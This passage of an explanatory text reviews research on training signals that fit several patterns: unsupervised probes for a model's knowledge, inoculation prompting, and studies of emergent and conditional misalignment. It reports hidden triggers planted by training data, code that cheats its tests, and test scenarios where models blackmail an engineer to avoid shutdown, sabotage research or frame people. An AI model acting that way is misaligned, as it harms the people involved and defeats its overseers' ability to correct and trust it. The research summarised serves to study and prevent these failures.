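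Questions aimed at disagreements between candidate groupings can hide the fact that none of them is what the user wants. Suppose the user wants to separate indoor animals from outdoor ones, and the program offers only species and colour. Any answer to a question about one white cat will still favour one of the two. More answers may eventually contradict both and reveal the problem, but a program that stops after one label will not collect them.

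Khanzadeh and colleagues' method for certifying that models agree has the same weakness. In one experiment, they tested networks that bypassed an internal unit every candidate relied on, so some certificates were false with no sign of it. Twenty further checks, chosen at random, exposed 69% of the false certificates.

Random labels are inefficient for choosing between two rules but useful for checking the chosen one. If the user's real criterion is unrelated to the chosen grouping, each random label agrees with the grouping about half the time, and the chance that 20 labels all agree is about one in a million. Smaller errors are easier to miss. If the chosen rule misclassifies 5% of the animals, 20 random labels will all agree with it 36% of the time.

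## Language models whose training signal fits several patterns

Twenty random labels can check a rule only if somebody knows the correct answers. When a language model answers questions that are too hard for its users, there may be nobody who does. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that ordinary training doesn't solve this problem, because a model that imitates human text learns to repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained to please human raters can learn errors that the raters fail to notice. But truth is useful for many tasks, so a model may still represent it in its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Burns and colleagues tried to find this representation without labels, much as k-means finds species or colour in the embeddings of photographs.

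### A search for consistent answers

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's activations:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Record the language model's activations for both statements.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" statement, and the average "No" activation from each "No" statement. Otherwise the final word would be the most salient difference between the two.
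4. Train the probe to turn the activations for a statement x into p(x), the probability that x is true.

The probe sees no labels. It minimises the average over all questions of

$$L = \left[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\right]^2+\min\left(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\right)^2$$

The first term rewards consistency, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence. The table shows the loss for one question.

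| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe could output 0.5 for every statement if the loss had only the first term, or label every statement false if it had only the second. The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so CCS can at best separate true statements from false ones without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better score, as clustering accuracy does when matching clusters to labels.

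Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance their yes and no answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In the most encouraging test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading questions mostly did not affect the other models' answers.

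### Why any yes-or-no feature will do

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions is. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, on any basis at all, such as whether the question mentions an animal. Suppose a probe gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its loss on each question is

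$$\left[h-(1-(1-h))\right]^2+\min(h,\,1-h)^2 = 0$$

The first term is zero because the two h's cancel, and the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero, so the loss is as low as it can be. One hundred yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of answers, and all of them belong to the solution set, even at a margin of zero.

A second theorem covers probes that output probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 for the two statements about cats, and so answers "yes". Subtracting both numbers from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which means "no". The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases. The confidence term changes, but only because the original loss is unintentionally lower for low probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by measuring the distance to the nearer of 0 and 1, so that the subtraction leaves the whole loss unchanged. One can therefore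 change a probe's answer to any question without changing its corrected loss.

These theorems show that rival probes exist, but not that training finds them. A CCS probe takes a weighted sum of activations. With enough questions, this restriction rules out many of the 10³⁰ answer sets, but with more activations than statements, a weighted sum can usually fit any answers. Which of the remaining sets the probe learns depends on its inductive bias, and Farquhar and colleagues found no reason to expect that bias to favour truth.

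### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

They then tested CCS on film reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative, adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. K-means and a method based on the first principal component instead separated the prompts by the added word. CCS did so perfectly for many of its 50 random seeds, which changed only the probe's starting values.

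Real prompts seldom end in an irrelevant word such as "Banana", so a second experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice, which was positive or negative at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A single mention of her opinion did not have this effect on a version of the T5 model fine-tuned to follow instructions, but repeating it several times did. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not represent anyone's opinion and may only detect whether the word Alice used matches the word at the end of the statement.

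In a third experiment, the prompt included a description of Alice, who disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies, but not her answer for the text being classified. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, although they classified other topics well. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic.

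Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations contained the right answers. The difficulty was that these answers were not salient enough, as with colour in CLIP's embeddings. CCS also agreed with the principal-component method, which does not use consistency, more often than would be expected from their accuracies. Much of the success of CCS therefore seems to come from pairing the statements, and little from its special loss.

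One response is to remove the distracting feature. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), that clusters the pairs of activations and then subtracts the average within each cluster. If the bananas and the sheds form two clusters, this removes the difference between them. But the next most salient feature may not be knowledge either, as the Cluster-norm paper points out.

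Burns had also suggested listing the few features in a model that behave like truth and working out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few. A model predicts internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth.

### Labels that predict one another

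Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to narrow the choice with a stricter test of coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of labels D that maximises

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples})-I(D)$$

P is the probability the language model assigns to label $y_i$ for example $x_i$, given the other examples and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true, and α sets the balance between predictability and avoiding contradictions. Without I(D), the method could give every example the same label, which would make the labels perfectly predictable.

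There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and builds from there. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise U. To avoid getting stuck on an early mistake, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, but less often as the search goes on.

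Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned pre-trained Llama models on the labels ICM found. The table compares the results with CCS and with fine-tuning on labels from outside the model.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

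The outside labels are correct answers in the first two rows and the judgements of single crowdworkers in the third. ICM also worked for identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task people do poorly. It scored 79.7%, compared with 80.5% for training on correct labels and about 60% for human judges. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model built from ICM's labels. On average, this assistant matched one trained on Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

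This is much stronger evidence than CCS produced, but several patterns can still satisfy the objective. A model that has seen 99 of the 100 animals in the square labelled by species can infer the rule and predict the last label almost with certainty, so the sum of logarithms is close to its maximum of zero. The sum is also close to zero if the labels follow colour. Random labels would score about 100 × log ½ = −69, so ICM rejects incoherent groupings, but its objective does not favour species over colour.

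In practice the prompt helps to choose among the patterns, because it states a criterion in words, such as whether a claim is true or which reply is more helpful. Wen and colleagues tested a case where the prompt didn't convey the criterion. They imagined a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Labels that followed the sun rule would probably have been coherent too, but nothing in the prompt directed the search toward them.

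### Truth in competition with other features

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets make these methods look better than they are, because truth is often the most salient feature in them. They tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, before any training as assistants, on datasets where truth was not the most salient feature. Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapping, which needs less computation. In bootstrapping, the model labels examples, reads its own labels and labels the examples again. Earlier work had found that the two methods produce similarly accurate labels, but fine-tuning on ICM's labels might have given different results.

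In one test, the 8-billion-parameter model had to tell correct maths solutions from incorrect ones, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions at random. This sycophancy cue cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the cue had a larger effect because it was more salient to the model.

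Another test used political statements with two unrelated labels, factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness. When the prompt asked for correctness, most methods still sorted the statements by leaning. So stating the criterion in words was not enough for most of these methods, although it had been for many of the image-clustering methods. The models were small and answered without writing out any reasoning, so a current assistant might follow the same instruction more faithfully.

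#### Combining predictors and adding easy labels

One possible remedy is to combine many unsupervised predictors in the hope that some track the truth. This resembles training several disagreeing hypotheses, except that the predictions are pooled and nobody chooses among them. In the test of factual correctness, an ensemble of up to 256 principal components avoided detecting political leaning instead. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the same kind of ensemble failed on a set of news comments, where most methods tended to detect toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

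The other remedy is to train the probe on labels for a much easier task, with the aim that it will also work on the harder one. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, sometimes adding the CCS loss on the harder task. With the larger Llama model, a probe trained only on the number statements told safe computer commands from malicious ones with an AUC of 0.87. No method that learned from the commands themselves exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of its training examples were safe. With the smaller model, the same training on number statements gave an AUC of only 0.67. Easy labels can therefore help a great deal, but one success with one model is too little evidence that they are reliable, and they did not prevent the failures with political leaning.

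The methods were also overconfident on questions with no factual answer. When the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, bootstrapping ended up marking all the liberal opinions as correct. That mistake is easy to see, but these methods are meant for cases where nobody has the right answers, so a probe that had found political leaning instead of truth could go unnoticed.

### Two traits in every training example

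Developers fine-tune a model on examples of what they want, but those examples may also contain other traits. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the extreme case in which two traits always occur together. They rewrote the answers to a set of maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. In the terms of the shelter example, the correlation r between the two traits was 1. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals.

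The developer may want only the capitals, but writing English in capitals is not in the solution set, because every training answer is in Spanish. Tan and colleagues brought a suitable rule into the set by adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example. The answers then fit the rule "use capitals, and use Spanish when told to", though they still fit "always use Spanish and capitals". When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the model almost never used Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

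This technique is called inoculation prompting. The proposed explanation is that training changes a model less when the example is less surprising. If the model gives Spanish a probability p, the loss is −log p, and the pressure to make Spanish more likely is proportional to 1 − p. If the instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.99, the pressure falls from 0.99 to 0.01, making it about a hundred times weaker. The capital letters are as surprising as before, so the model still learns to use them.

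An experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, supports this account. Tan and colleagues first taught the model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish. A similar attempt with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

#### Restaurant reviews and rigged code

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, developed the same idea independently and applied it to a spurious feature. They trained a Llama model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this relationship. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher scores recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious feature. Instructions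 that named food or shoe size did much worse, so the developer has to identify the right feature. Training normally and then telling the model at test time to disregard ambiance made little difference.

In another experiment, every training example was a piece of code that passed the one visible test by cheating, for instance by returning the expected value without computing it. With two of the four instructions tested, the fine-tuned model wrote more correct programs than before training. It presumably learned from these examples to follow instructions and write valid code without also learning to cheat.

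The instruction that works best is usually the one that brings out the unwanted trait most strongly before training. The correlation between the two effects was 0.90 in the ambiance experiment and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three others. Surprise may not be the whole explanation, because in the main coding experiment the instructions reduced cheating after training even though none of them made the untrained model cheat. The method is also sensitive to wording. When the unwanted trait was agreement with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did not.

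#### Removing a concept from the activations

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a concept from the model's activations during training and leaves the prompts unchanged. In the simplest case, if a direction v of length 1 represents colour, an activation a becomes a − (a·v)v. The result has no component along v, so the model can't use that component to fit the training examples. Someone has to find the direction first, and if two concepts share a direction, removing it weakens both. Inoculation needs no access to the model's internals, so it also suits developers who fine-tune a commercial model through an online service.

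### Prompts that bring the unwanted trait back

Inoculated training data contain no examples of how the model should behave without the instruction. They fit both the rule "use Spanish when told to" and the rule "use Spanish when the prompt resembles the training prompts". This ambiguity matters more when the unwanted trait is dangerous. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code often behave badly on unrelated subjects, for example by giving harmful medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues almost eliminated it by putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the training examples.

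*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless prompts could bring the bad behaviour back. One experiment mixed 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, with 3,000 ordinary examples. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same unusual format as those 90 questions. When the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was added during training, the model gave that name at most 1% of the time in seven of ten runs.

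Repeating that instruction after training raised the rate to nearly 100%. Models from some runs also adopted the persona after "When roleplaying, be funny!", or even after "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The rate for the funny prompt ranged from 0% to 90% across random seeds, as one would expect if the data left the trigger underspecified. A different inoculation prompt worked better, since the persona returned only when the later prompt closely resembled it.

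Two changes to the training data weakened such triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When another model had written the wrong answers, repeating the instruction later produced misaligned replies to unrelated questions about 22% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was about 12%, and prompts that only resembled the instruction had no effect. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on its own answers also weakened the trigger, but the same change did not help Qwen3-32B. The second change, including written reasoning in the training examples, reduced the misaligned replies but did not eliminate them.

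Mixing bad examples with harmless ones can also produce a model that misbehaves only on certain prompts. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Fish and poison always appeared together in the training data, so a model that misbehaves only when fish or fishing is mentioned fits that data perfectly.

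### Examples of good conduct and reasons for it

Examples of good behaviour can fit several patterns too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's models behave in fictional scenarios where the model has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. A transcript in which the model declines the unethical option fits both the rule "act ethically" and the rule "decline in scenarios of this kind".

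They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour in similar scenarios. They then tried transcripts that also explained the ethical reasons for that behaviour, and conversations in which a user facing a dilemma asks for advice. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes. A token is a word or part of a word.

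| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers produced the reasoning by giving the model extra instructions about its values while it wrote the transcripts, and they deleted those instructions before training. The drop from 15% to 3% suggests that the reasoning ruled out narrow rules that were consistent with the actions alone.

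The advice data are a better test of this because the model never faces a dilemma itself in them, so it cannot simply learn to recognise the scenario. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated check of its behaviour than the models trained on similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

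However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to agree more closely with its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. This may have improved the recommendations as well as the reasons. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, so the advice format alone was not enough.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Together these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither focused on blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The researchers don't know exactly why the stories help, and they did most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

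A document that describes Claude's values also leaves open whether the model trained on it has those values. After this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The difference persisted when the researchers added conversations in which the assistant answered in line with the constitution, and it remained in Claude Opus 4.5.
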